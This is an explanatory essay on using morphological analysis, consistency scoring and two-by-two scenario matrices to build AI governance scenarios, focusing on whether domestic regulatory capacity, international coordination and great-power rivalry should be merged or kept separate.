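# Morphological analysis and consistency scoring for AI governance scenarios

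## Three governance variables that tend to move together

A scenario describes one way the future might turn out, and a scenario set is a small group of deliberately different scenarios. To build a scenario set with morphological analysis, analysts list the uncertain variables, give each a few possible levels, and consider every combination. They then use consistency scoring to decide which combinations are coherent enough to keep. Both methods are useful in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies might steer advanced AI, because the relevant political conditions are hard to forecast and hard to separate.

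### What a scenario set is for

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures against which British policymakers can test their policies, a typical use of scenarios. Officials place a policy in each future and look for where it fails. A policy that works in only one depends on that future arriving. The office left new UK government action out of the scenarios so that officials could test such action against them, and it did not estimate how likely each scenario is.

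Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI strategy, argues that the forecasting record on AI is poor. In a large survey, experts' answers changed with the wording of the question, and forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. In another project, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and domain experts debated AI risk for months, but their views did not converge. A separate analysis of AI questions found that forecasters did somewhat better. Convergence Analysis therefore uses scenarios to complement forecasts. If a strategy succeeds in some scenarios and fails in others, it becomes worth forecasting the relative likelihood of those scenarios.

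There is also an older, psychological argument from business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* describes a US Secretary of War who ridiculed the idea that aircraft could sink battleships, and recommends scenarios as a remedy for such overconfidence.

Scenario builders choose only a few variables, mainly because the number of combinations grows so fast. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, calculates that ten factors with three possible developments each give about 59,000 combinations. Convergence Analysis puts the limit of unaided reasoning at around four to six variables, depending on how many levels each one has. The usual test, which the Government Office for Science applied, is to include a variable if it is both highly important and highly uncertain. An important trend that nobody doubts can go into every scenario as background.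 For example, AI capabilities keep improving in all five of the office's scenarios, and only the pace varies.

### Domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry

Three variables come up repeatedly when people think about how governments will handle advanced AI.

Domestic capacity is the ability of governments that host frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable systems) to monitor and constrain what those developers do. It is high when government inspectors can examine a model in training and order a halt, and very low when the government learns about a model only once the developer announces it publicly.

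Coordination means commitments between states on AI that are in operation. A summit declaration that nobody acts on does not count.

Rivalry is the degree to which great powers treat AI as a contest for relative advantage, so in an intense rivalry a government may accept a worse outcome for itself if the outcome for its competitor is even worse.

Each variable can take one of three levels, which for domestic capacity run from weak to strong, though the exact boundaries need to be defined with some care. Convergence Analysis observes that a condition that is fixed for one actor may be one that another can change. For example, US domestic capacity is a policy choice for the US government but a fixed condition for a ministry in London.

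The three might move together partly because domestic capacity affects coordination. A government cannot keep a promise about companies that it cannot observe, and other governments know this, so they have less reason to make promises in return. An agreement does not remove the problem. In the Government Office for Science's "Augmented Growth" scenario, allied countries align on safety standards, but confirming compliance remains difficult.

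Coordination and rivalry are linked because each side worries that it will honour a deal while the other cheats. The more a government cares about staying ahead, the more this worry matters.

Intense rivalry could go with either weak or strong domestic capacity, depending on how governments treat their own AI companies. A government that wants its developers to win a race will hesitate to slow them down. The Government Office for Science describes US policy as having moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach aimed at global leadership, and in its "Take-Off" scenario an arms race between the United States and China pushes safety aside. But a government that regards AI models as strategic assets might want more control over their developers, if only to stop a rival from stealing the models.

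Setting that complication aside, the links favour two familiar futures. One has capable governments, working agreements and low rivalry, while the other has weak governments, no agreements and an intense race. A scenario writer thinking of these two futures may conclude that the three variables are really one.

### Correlation, influence and inconsistency

Whether that conclusion is sound depends on which of three relations "move together" refers to. Each has different consequences for a scenario set.

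Correlation means that two levels often occur together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone could observe 100 possible futures and count them as follows.

| | Binding agreements | No binding agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 5 | 45 |
| Less than intense rivalry | 45 | 5 |

In this table, the correlation between intense rivalry and binding agreements is −0.8, where −1 would mean that every future contains exactly one of the two. That is very strong by the standards of social science, but five of the 100 futures still contain both. A planner who discards the combination because of the correlation has no plan for those five futures.

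Strategic rivals can still agree on shared rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, during the Cold War. At the most cooperative end of the Government Office for Science's "Global cooperation" scale for AI, nations agree on shared governance standards while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persist. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but it warns that high capability could coexist with low adoption if legal, regulatory or cultural barriers remain.

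Causal influence means that one level makes another more or less likely. If intense rivalry leads a government to relax its supervision of developers, then rivalry influences domestic capacity. Influence in the opposite direction is a separate question, since strong supervision in one country might reassure its rival a little or make no difference. Correlation has no direction, and it can also appear where neither variable influences the other. For example, a serious AI accident could raise both domestic capacity and coordination by prompting governments to strengthen supervision at home and sign agreements abroad in the same year.

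Two levels are inconsistent if they cannot occur together. Weak domestic capacity and binding coordination are a plausible example. Suppose that "binding" coordination requires each host government to enforce a limit on its developers, and that "weak" capacity means the government can neither see nor constrain what they do. A treaty could still exist, but governments could not enforce it, so the two levels exclude each other. This depends on the definitions. If "binding" meant only that governments had ratified a text, the two levels could occur together.

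A pair can be inconsistent even when its correlation is weak. In another hypothetical set of 100 futures, ten have binding coordination, ten have weak domestic capacity, none has both and eighty have neither. The correlation is only about −0.11, which most analysts would dismiss as negligible. The strength of a correlation therefore does not establish whether a pair is inconsistent.

*General Morphological Analysis* (2022), by the Swedish methodologist Tom Ritchey, allows analysts to exclude logical contradictions and also pairs that they judge highly improbable or implausible on empirical grounds. This is reasonable, since few political combinations are logically impossible. But it also means that analysts can exclude a pair just because its two conditions have rarely occurred together. An analyst who has rarely seen rivals cooperate, for example, may mark that pair as implausible and feel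 that the method has justified the exclusion. Ritchey's partial safeguard is to stay open to strange combinations that at first seem impossible. Those combinations may be the most valuable ones in a scenario set meant to test policies, because existing plans are least likely to cover them.

### Merging the variables or pruning the combinations

Scenario writers can therefore merge domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry into one composite axis, running for example from "weak governance" to "strong governance", and cross it with a second axis to obtain four scenarios. This is quick and easy to explain, but it leaves out futures in which the three variables do not move together. Alternatively, writers can keep the variables separate. Three variables with three levels each give 27 configurations, where a configuration is one level chosen for each variable. The writers then remove the configurations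 that are internally inconsistent.

Published scenarios sometimes combine related variables and sometimes separate them, even within the same document. The Government Office for Science's "Global cooperation" scale combines rivalry and coordination. But the office removed labour displacement from the adoption variable when it revised its earlier scenarios, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Convergence Analysis describes a 14-variable study by Kilian and colleagues that lists race dynamics and international governance separately.

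Cross-consistency assessment (CCA) is one of the two main pruning methods. Analysts judge whether each pair of levels from different variables can coexist, then delete every configuration that contains an impossible pair.

In cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), analysts score how strongly each level of one variable promotes or hinders each level of the others. They then keep the configurations in which the combined influences don't push any variable towards a different level.

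Unlike CIB, which assesses influence, CCA thus assesses inconsistency, and Ritchey stresses that its judgements make no reference to direction or causality. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the aim of CIB as finding possible stable futures. Stability is a more demanding standard than coexistence, because two levels might coexist for a year in a configuration that the other variables would soon change.

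### Where the methods come from

General morphological analysis goes back to Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology. Biologists and linguists already used "morphology" for the study of form, and in the 1940s Zwicky extended the idea to problems of any kind. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reproduces one of his first examples, from 1948, on the design of a new telescope. Zwicky listed the relevant attributes, such as the recording device and the way light interacts with the optics, and wrote each attribute's possible values in a row. Choosing one value from every row gives one type of telescope. The table later became known as a Zwicky box. In 1962 he published a larger one for propulsion systems, with six variables and 576 theoretically possible engines.

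Zwicky's procedure called for examining every combination, which is feasible only while the table is small. In the early 1990s, researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency wanted a way to model military and organisational problems that resist meaningful quantification. *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2009) recounts that they first believed they had invented a new method, then discovered that Zwicky had developed it half a century earlier. The agency added advanced computer support in 1995, which let analysts judge pairs of levels and have the software delete whole configurations.

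Cross-impact analysis has a separate origin. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 after asking whether forecasts could be based on perceptions of how future events interact. They first applied it in a game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the rules. Each card showed an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to determine whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how much it raised or lowered the probabilities of other events. In 1968, at the University of California, Los Angeles, Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to play the game many times and count how often each event occurred.

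Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle kept the scoring of influences but dropped the probabilities. He developed cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. Analysts rate each influence on a simple scale from hindering to promoting, and an algorithm searches for self-sustaining configurations. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS at the University of Stuttgart, where the method is based, recommends such techniques for topics that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work through mentally.

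Herman Kahn, whom Weimer-Jehle credits with the modern concept of the scenario, thought that formal techniques got in the way of imagination. Weimer-Jehle replies that ten variables can influence one another in 90 ways, far more than anyone can weigh at once. This argument is weaker for domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry, which can influence one another in only six ways. With so few variables, a stronger reason to use a formal method is that it leaves what Ritchey calls an "audit trail", a written record of which combinations the analysts rejected and why, which other people can dispute.

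## Merging the variables into one axis of a two-by-two matrix

The two-by-two matrix is the best-known way to reduce a long list of uncertainties to a few scenarios. Writers choose two uncertainties, take the opposite ends of each, and write a story for each of the four pairings. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, credits Pierre Wack with creating the approach in the 1970s and associates it with the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. The review rates the technique highly but notes that consultants and organisations made it their default for all scenario work.

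### From a list of uncertainties to four stories

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes a step-by-step guide to the method. A team lists drivers, the forces that could shape the future, and rates each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty. A driver has a high impact if it affects many people or sectors, changes them deeply, or sets off changes in other drivers. The team judges certainty mainly by its own agreement, so a driver counts as certain if most members expect it to develop in the same way. This is convenient, but if the members share a mistaken assumption about a driver, they will rate that driver as certain and leave it off the axes.

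The team then picks two drivers that are both high-impact and highly uncertain. The drivers should also be independent, so that they don't overlap in scope or effects.

Next, the team names the two ends of each axis. UNDP asks for clear and specific ends, and for the pace of AI adoption it suggests "Rapid, equitable adoption" and "Slow, uneven adoption". This example merges two variables, speed and evenness, because adoption could be rapid and uneven. It is easy to do this without noticing, since two adjectives read more vividly than one.

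Crossing the axes gives four quadrants, and the team writes a narrative for each. In UNDP's illustration, fast technological adoption with low social cohesion becomes a fragmented world of technological elites and marginalised communities. The team also uses the drivers it left off the axes as background to every narrative.

*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes a longer, eight-stage version of the procedure from a 2011 book by Wright and Cairns. Most of the additional work comes before the choice of axes. Participants list driving forces individually and then as a group, sort them into clusters, name the clusters, and define two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. They then rank the clusters by impact and uncertainty.

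A workshop on AI governance could easily merge domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry when participants cluster their notes. Someone might put notes reading "supervision of developers", "AI treaties" and "US–China race" in one pile and label it "governance", and if that pile ranks highly, it becomes an axis.

### How three variables become one axis

Strong domestic capacity and binding coordination point towards the well-governed end of such an axis, but intense rivalry points towards the opposite end. The writers therefore have to reverse the rivalry scale before combining it with the other two variables.

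| Variable | "Weak governance" end | "Strong governance" end |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | Weak | Strong |
| Coordination | None | Binding |
| Rivalry | Intense | Low |

The two ends are the familiar futures in which capacity, coordination and rivalry all line up.

Suppose that the writers use the pace of AI progress as their second axis. The four stories might then look like this.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
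|---|---|---|
| Strong governance | Inspectors keep up easily. The agreed limits rarely bind, and governments argue over whether they still need them. | Inspectors find a dangerous capability before release. The host government orders a halt, and its treaty partners verify it. |
| Weak governance | States and companies race for modest advantages. Harm builds up slowly enough for governments to react afterwards. | Governments learn of new capabilities from company announcements, and none of them dares to slow down first. |

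These stories are reasonable, and a policy team could use them right away, but the axis works less well between its two ends. If the writers score each variable from 0 to 2, with rivalry reversed, and add up the scores, the axis runs from 0 to 6. A world with partial capacity, limited coordination and managed rivalry scores 3, as does one with strong capacity, no coordination and managed rivalry. In the first, governments everywhere have taken half-measures, while in the second, each great power supervises its own developers closely but makes no commitments to other countries. A diplomat would prepare very differently for these two worlds.

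### The case for merging

Four stories are few enough for a mixed group to remember and argue about. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists diverse groups, flexibility and speed among the hallmarks of the matrix. Having only four scenarios is a serious advantage when meeting time is short. In October 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) spent a day and a half discussing the future of global AI governance with non-member countries, business representatives and trade unions (OECD, 2024). If that means twelve working hours, the participants could have spent three hours on each of four scenarios, but less than half an hour on each of 27 configurations.

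Merging also avoids wasting space on separate axes for strongly correlated variables. In the earlier example of 100 hypothetical futures, only five combine intense rivalry with binding agreements, and only five combine milder rivalry with no such agreements. A matrix with rivalry on one axis and coordination on the other would devote two of its four scenarios to those ten futures. It would also leave no axis for the pace of AI progress, which might matter more than either.

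Wright and Cairns turned this argument into a rule, which Roth and colleagues quote. If the team finds one or more of the four combinations implausible, the two factors are not independent. The team can then combine them into one factor and choose another from its ranked list for the second axis.

The rule works well for the 100 futures above, where both mixed combinations are rare, but badly when only one of them is implausible. For example, under strict definitions, weak domestic capacity rules out binding coordination, but strong capacity is possible without any coordination.

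| | No coordination | Binding coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity | Plausible | Implausible |
| Strong capacity | Plausible | Plausible |

A team that follows the rule merges capacity and coordination into one axis, with the top-left and bottom-right cells as its ends. This removes the implausible combination, but also the plausible one at the bottom left. Deleting only the implausible cell would keep three usable worlds.

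Another argument for merging the variables is that experts have little history from which to judge how they combine. Keeping the variables separate requires judging which combinations are consistent, including, for example, how binding AI agreements fare under intense rivalry. Experts' forecasts about AI already change with the wording of a question, so finer questions might only produce more noise. Convergence Analysis describes how two researchers, Hua and Belfield, had too many combinations to judge in a study of EU competition law. Their variables gave 486, so they mostly examined the law against each variable separately.

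That approach loses the effects of combinations, which a matrix at least partly preserves. In an example from Convergence Analysis, someone might prefer slow AI progress in general but prefer fast progress if making AI safe turns out to be easy. A matrix with governance on one axis and pace on the other can capture this kind of effect. A merged axis also lets the experts contribute what they know if they can say something useful about governance as a whole but nothing reliable about its parts.

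Merging the variables still requires the difficult judgement. Writers who put all three on one axis have judged that the mixed combinations are too unlikely or too unimportant to include as scenarios. An expert who cannot say whether strong capacity goes with intense rivalry has no grounds for that judgement either.

### What researchers found when they examined the axes

Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, observed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years as they built and applied scenario axes. They found that sharing a pair of axes did not unify the participants' different views of the future, contrary to what scenario theorists and practitioners often suggest. Three understandings of what the axes were for existed side by side: a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation".

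On a natural reading, the difference between these metaphors matters a good deal for a merged axis. Builders take a scaffold down once the house stands, so a writer who treats the governance axis as a scaffold may feel free to write a story with strict domestic supervision and no treaty. A colleague who treats the axis as the foundation would call that story a mistake. The two could work on the same matrix for months before discovering that they disagree.

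The study covered one Dutch institute, which limits how far its findings generalize. But Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, also found that planners interpret the matrix in significantly different ways, even within a single school of scenario planning. They contrast two interpretations, "grid" and "frames", and describe the advantages and drawbacks of each. They think the method is harder than it looks, and they want planners to choose an interpretation deliberately, which they expect to make the method more rigorous.

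A defender of the matrix can accept all this and reply that colleagues who understand an axis differently can write down at the start what it means and how strictly the stories must follow it. Keeping the three variables apart would also take this work, because colleagues would then have three sets of levels to define.

Van 't Klooster later co-wrote guidance for PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency formed when the institute she had studied merged with another. In *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*, Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2019) argue that the best way to build scenarios depends on the purpose, the type of scenario and the resources available. They normally include only the five to seven strongest driving forces, because each additional one makes the analysis more complex and explains less. This supports using few variables,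 but a limit of five to seven still leaves room for domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry as separate entries.

Roth and colleagues ask whether the two ends of an axis form a "true distinction", meaning that the ends do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The governance axis fails this test because a world with strong capacity, no coordination and intense rivalry is at neither end, however carefully the writers define the ends.

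Roth and colleagues show how much a matrix can omit, using a published one on digital transformation by Bodrožić and Adler. One axis runs from laissez-faire to proactive public policy, and the other from the management of business processes to management through community and collaboration. Roth and colleagues treat each of the four ends as a separate factor that can be present or absent. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, of which the matrix shows four. In one of the other twelve, an entrepreneurial state competes with private entrepreneurs in a laissez-faire economy, and both styles of management are common.

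The figure of twelve missing scenarios overstates the loss, since Roth and colleagues list the combinations without checking whether each is plausible. They find it understandable that designers omit the case where all four factors are absent. They also recommend their approach mainly where a matrix seems too reductive, and accept that a matrix of true distinctions is enough elsewhere. Still, the entrepreneurial state is a coherent idea that nobody would find by looking at the original four quadrants.

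A merged axis also makes policy tests harder to interpret, because if three conditions always change together, nobody can tell which one caused the result. Suppose a ministry wants national AI safety institutes to exchange reports of serious incidents. The plan works in the strong-governance scenarios but fails in the weak-governance ones, where governments have no access to developers and therefore no reports to exchange. The ministry concludes that it should help other countries train inspectors. But its matrix has no scenario that combines strong capacity with intense rivalry. In that world, more inspectors would not help, because inspectors are already in place and their governments classify what they find.

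### Two published matrices

The OECD organised its 2024 discussion with a matrix whose axes are "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". The scenarios differ in how much the global governance system prioritises each. In the ideal scenario, trustworthy AI benefits everyone. Two "suboptimal" scenarios achieve one aim at the expense of the other, and the worst case achieves neither.

These axes describe what governance accomplishes, but not which institutions accomplish it. A safe world might have strict national regulators that barely communicate with one another, or a treaty that most countries observe, and both would fall in the same half of the matrix. This is defensible if the participants want to debate goals, as they did here, but it is less useful to an official who must choose between funding a regulator and negotiating a treaty.

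The OECD also asked participants to discuss changing global power dynamics in all four scenarios, which is a sensible way to cover an important subject without giving it an axis. But participants cannot see how rivalry affects safety when everything else stays the same unless they imagine each scenario twice, once with intense rivalry and once with low rivalry.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025) covers the world economy in 2030. The Forum had surveyed 25 chief strategy officers about which global trends would most affect the strategies of multinational companies. The commercialisation of AI and other new technologies came first, chosen by 72% of them, and geoeconomic fragmentation came second, chosen by 52%. The Forum built its axes around these two subjects. It did not give an axis to rising government intervention in the economy, a separate option that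 32% chose.

One axis covers the pace and depth of technology adoption. The other runs from a stable, predictable, rules-based global order to a volatile, conflict-prone, fragmented one, so it merges two variables close to coordination and rivalry.

| | Slow, concentrated adoption | Fast, widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Stable order | Cautious Stability | Digitalized Order |
| Volatile order | Geotech Spheres | Tech-based Survival |

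The stories are more nuanced than the axis. In "Digitalized Order", the United States and China strike a "grand bargain" that stops their trade wars from escalating further and makes their strategic rivalry more predictable without ending it. The Forum thus combines an agreement with continuing rivalry in the same world, as a writer might who treats the axis as a starting point. But the matrix has no companion story in which the same bargain accompanies a more intense rivalry, or in which rivalry subsides without a bargain.

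The stories also include domestic regulation. In "Tech-based Survival", from *The new economy will not be 'back to normal'. Here is why* (Karunska and Khachatryan, 2025), diverging regulatory systems raise companies' compliance costs. A country with different rules from its neighbours might enforce them very well or hardly at all, so this story is compatible with both strong and weak domestic capacity.

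A few months earlier, the Forum had divided the subject differently for a white paper on competitiveness in 2030, building four scenarios around geopolitical volatility and regulatory stringency (Shine and Karunska, 2025). This separates regulation from geopolitics, presumably because companies that want to know where they can compete care a great deal about how strict the rules are.

### How much a merged axis loses

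A simple model gives a rough idea of the size of the loss. Suppose that domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables) across possible futures, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. Rivalry is reversed so that a higher value of any variable means a better-governed world.

Statisticians can represent two of the variables as a cloud of points, each point a future, scattered evenly in all directions around a centre. Each variable measures how far a point lies along its own arrow from the centre, and the cosine of the angle between the arrows equals the correlation. For a correlation of 0.6, the angle is about 53 degrees. A line through the centre at right angles to each arrow separates the futures in which that variable is above its median from those in which it is below. These two lines also cross at 53 degrees,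 so the futures in which one variable is above its median and the other below fill two opposite wedges of 53 degrees each. Together the wedges cover 106 of the 360 degrees, or about 30% of all futures. In general, the share is arccos(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

If the three variables in a future don't all fall on the same side of their medians, one is on one side and two are on the other, so exactly two of the three pairs are split. Adding the probabilities that each pair is split (3 × 29.5%) therefore counts each of these futures twice. The probability of such a future is half that total, or about 44%.

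If three variables each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the composite formed by adding them has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.6 = 6.6. Its covariance with each variable is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The squared correlation between the composite and any one variable is therefore 2.2² / 6.6, or about 0.73, so the composite keeps about 73% of the variables' total variance.

| Correlation between each pair | Two given variables on opposite sides of their medians | At least one of three out of line | Variance that the composite keeps |
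|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 44% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 31% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 22% | 93% |

The composite axis keeps 73% of the variance, but knowing exactly where a future lies on it still leaves about half of the original uncertainty about each variable, measured by standard deviation (the square root of the missing 27% is 0.52). Even at a correlation of 0.9, which would be extraordinary for political variables, more than a fifth of futures would combine high values of some variables with low values of others.

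The median is arguably a harsh test of merging, since a future in which capacity is just above its median and coordination just below does not need its own story. A stricter test divides each variable into thirds and counts only the futures in which one variable is in its best third while another is in its worst. At a correlation of 0.6, numerical integration gives about 15%. This is much less than the 44% found with the median, but these are the futures in which a plan made for either end of the axis is most likely to go wrong.

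Equal correlations are also a generous assumption. Intense rivalry could go with either weak or strong domestic capacity, so those two variables might hardly correlate. If their correlation is zero and the other two remain at 0.6, the share of futures with a variable out of line rises from 44% to about 55%. On the other hand, the normal distribution gives every combination some probability. If weak capacity and binding coordination exclude each other, some of the futures counted as out of line cannot happen.

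The correlations in the table are assumed values, chosen to show how the loss changes. To estimate the real values, researchers would have to score the three variables for many countries and years on consistent definitions. The margin of error would be wide, because only a few governments host frontier developers and they have been making AI policy for only a few years. Researchers could instead calculate correlations from expert surveys, such as the one in which Kilian and colleagues collected forecasts about race dynamics and international governance. Those correlations would show which forecasts experts tend to make together, but they would be only as informative about the future as the forecasts themselves, a limitation Convergence Analysis points out for scenarios drawn from the same survey.

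## Defining the variables and their levels

Analysts need definitions that two people would apply to the same situation in the same way, whether they want to measure how domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry correlate or to list their combinations. A loose definition can make two variables correlate even if nothing in the world connects them.

### Building a morphological field

Ritchey describes the principle of morphological analysis as splitting a complex concept into simple, one-dimensional ones, then recombining these to find all the other concepts they can form. "Governance" is a complex concept that might be split into capacity, coordination and rivalry. Each part becomes a variable with its own list of levels, and these lists together make up the morphological field.

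A field of *n* variables with *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ levels contains *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ configurations. In Ritchey's toy example, five colours, five textures and three sizes give 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 kinds of object. Domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry, with three levels each, give the 27 configurations counted earlier. A fourth variable with three levels would raise the number to 81, although the number of pairs of levels grows much more slowly.

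This product counts every possible future exactly once only if the levels of each variable are exhaustive and mutually exclusive.

Levels are exhaustive if every future falls under one of them. If a team gave coordination only the levels "incident channel" and "treaty", the field would have no place for a world without commitments between states. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes a related problem, in which a level of one variable is incompatible with every level of another. Ritchey's remedy is an "off-switch", an extra level such as "none of the above" or "not relevant". For coordination, the off-switch is the level "none".

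Levels are mutually exclusive if no future falls under two of them. An incident channel, joint testing and limits on training fail this condition, since two governments could have all three at once. Ritchey calls such a list an AND-list and accepts it in a model if the analysts handle the logic properly. But three items that can each be present or absent make 2³ = 8 states of coordination, and the field grows from 27 configurations to 8 × 3 × 3 = 72. It is easier to rank the arrangements and record only the highest one governments have reached.

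Some cases seem to fit more than one level of a variable, and the analyst has to decide which one applies. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) uses a seven-variable field for the discovery of extraterrestrial life, in which the sign of life can be either electromagnetic or physical. A telescope image of an alien spacecraft seems to be both, because it reaches the telescope as light. Voros classifies the sign as physical, since the light only carries information about the spacecraft. Similarly, in AI governance, a treaty that governments have ratified but never used could count as binding because of its text, or as no coordination because nothing has happened under it.

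In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen built a field of security threats for Norwegian defence planners. He recommends choosing each variable's two extremes first, then filling in the range between them. For domestic capacity, the extremes can be the earlier examples of very low and high capacity.

The number of levels in between is partly guesswork at the start. If workshop participants disagree, Ritchey suggests provisionally accepting the longer list. After comparing the levels with those of the other variables, the analysts can merge two neighbouring levels that always get the same verdict and split any level that covers cases deserving different verdicts.

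### How a definition can build the correlation in

A team might define coordination as "agreements on AI that national regulators enforce", because an agreement that nobody enforces achieves little. This definition already includes domestic capacity, as does the strict definition of "binding" discussed earlier.

Consider 100 hypothetical futures in which strong capacity and a signed treaty each occur half the time and have no connection with each other.

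| | Strong capacity | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | 25 | 25 |
| No treaty signed | 25 | 25 |

The correlation between capacity and treaties is zero. Now suppose the team counts a future as coordinated only if regulators can enforce the treaty.

| | Strong capacity | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 25 | 0 |
| No coordination | 25 | 50 |

The correlation rises to 0.58, although the futures are the same. This is close to the 0.6 assumed earlier to show how much a merged axis loses. The team could study capacity and coordination for months and then merge them because of a respectable correlation that its own wording created.

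A recent European rule shows how domestic capacity can fall while coordination stays the same. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December, and that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce it. If one member state dismissed its officials who enforce the ban, coordination as the team defines it would fall, even though no state had withdrawn from the shared rule. If the two variables were defined separately, only domestic capacity would fall.

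The team can repair the definition by treating a commitment as in operation if governments have acted on it together, for example by sending an alert, exchanging test results or convening a treaty body. Governments can do these things without legal power over private developers, who may volunteer the information. Some commitments don't involve private developers, such as a promise to keep humans in command of weapons that a government's own armed forces operate.

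A drawback of the repaired definition is that two governments that exchange notifications on time would count as coordinated even if companies in both countries ignored the agreed limits. But that future is coherent and rather worrying, so a scenario set should be able to include it.

Rivalry is even easier to define badly. If a team defines intense rivalry as great powers having no agreements on AI, it has just renamed the lowest level of coordination. If it defines the other levels the same way, each level of rivalry corresponds to exactly one level of coordination, so the two variables have three possible combinations instead of nine, and the field has nine configurations instead of 27. The name "managed rivalry" makes this mistake more likely, because people naturally imagine the rivalry being managed through agreements.

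A better definition is based on what governments do to hold one another back, especially when doing so hurts their own interests. A government that forbids its chip makers to sell to a rival gives up revenue to slow the rival down. It is treating AI as a contest for relative advantage, even if it has signed a treaty with that rival.

### The running field

With these repairs, the field has the following levels.

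| Variable | Level | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | Weak | The host government can neither legally demand information about an unreleased model nor order its developer to stop training it or withhold it. |
| | Partial | The host government can do one of these things but not the other. |
| | Strong | The host government can do both. |
| Coordination | None | Great powers that host frontier developers have not yet acted together on any shared commitment about AI. |
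| | Limited | They have acted on at least one such commitment, but not on a treaty that limits the development or use of AI. |
| | Binding | They have acted on a treaty in force that limits the development or use of AI. |
| Rivalry | Low | No great power has a measure in force to hold back another's AI. |
| | Managed | At least one has such a measure, but none has added or tightened one in the past twelve months. |
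| | Intense | At least one has added or tightened such a measure in the past twelve months. |

In these definitions, a government "can" do something if it has the legal power and enough qualified staff to use it. A treaty that governments have ratified but never acted on counts as no coordination.

If host governments differ in capacity, the field uses the lowest level among them, since a poorly supervised developer in one country can cause harm in others. The drawback is that a world with one strict host and one lax host is recorded the same way as a world in which every host is lax. Writers who care about this difference can give the United States and China separate capacity variables, which raises the number of configurations to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

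Coordination needs a similar restriction, so its definition refers to great powers that host frontier developers. Without that reference, the binding AI law shared by the EU's 27 members might be enough to put the whole world at "binding".

Domestic capacity still combines two abilities, seeing what developers do and constraining it. A government has partial capacity if its inspectors can examine everything but can't stop any of it, or if it can order a halt but has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. This is a smaller version of the problem with the governance axis. Separating the two abilities, each either present or absent, would give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. The running field keeps them together for simplicity, but a team advising a new inspectorate should probably separate them.

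The twelve-month limit for rivalry is also arbitrary. Six months or two years would work just as well, provided the team chooses the limit before looking at the evidence.

### Must the variables be independent?

Voros would choose variables that are as independent as possible from the start, so that the field covers as many possibilities as it can. He calls such variables "orthogonal", like axes at right angles. UNDP's guide to the two-by-two matrix gives similar advice.

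Ritchey thinks morphologists can go too far in making variables orthogonal. His example is a study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme in the 1990s. One variable, the geographical priority for new shelters, had the level "only largest cities", and another, policy orientation, had the level "all get same shelter quality". These levels contradict each other by definition. Some critics attribute such contradictions to variables that are not orthogonal and conclude that the model is bad. Ritchey agrees about the cause but doesn't think it makes the model bad. The geographical variable came from an economic and technical feasibility study and the policy variable from a government programme, so the contradiction exposed a conflict between two official positions. The team might have missed this conflict if it had made the variables orthogonal first.

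Part of the disagreement is about what "independent" means. Two variables are independent in meaning if their definitions alone don't rule out any combination of their levels. They are causally independent if a change in one has no effect on the other. Johansen takes his criteria from Maria Stenström, who wants variables to be independent of each other but to have many internal connections. These criteria are easiest to reconcile if the variables only have to be independent in meaning.

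Requiring variables to be causally independent would have serious drawbacks for AI governance scenarios. Domestic capacity affects coordination, as explained earlier, and rivalry may affect both. A team that applied the rule strictly would have to drop two of the three variables or merge all three, which would recreate the composite axis. It would also have to decide how the variables influence one another before doing the analysis meant to examine those influences. The benefit would be a field in which every combination deserves attention and a policy test can change one condition without affecting the others.

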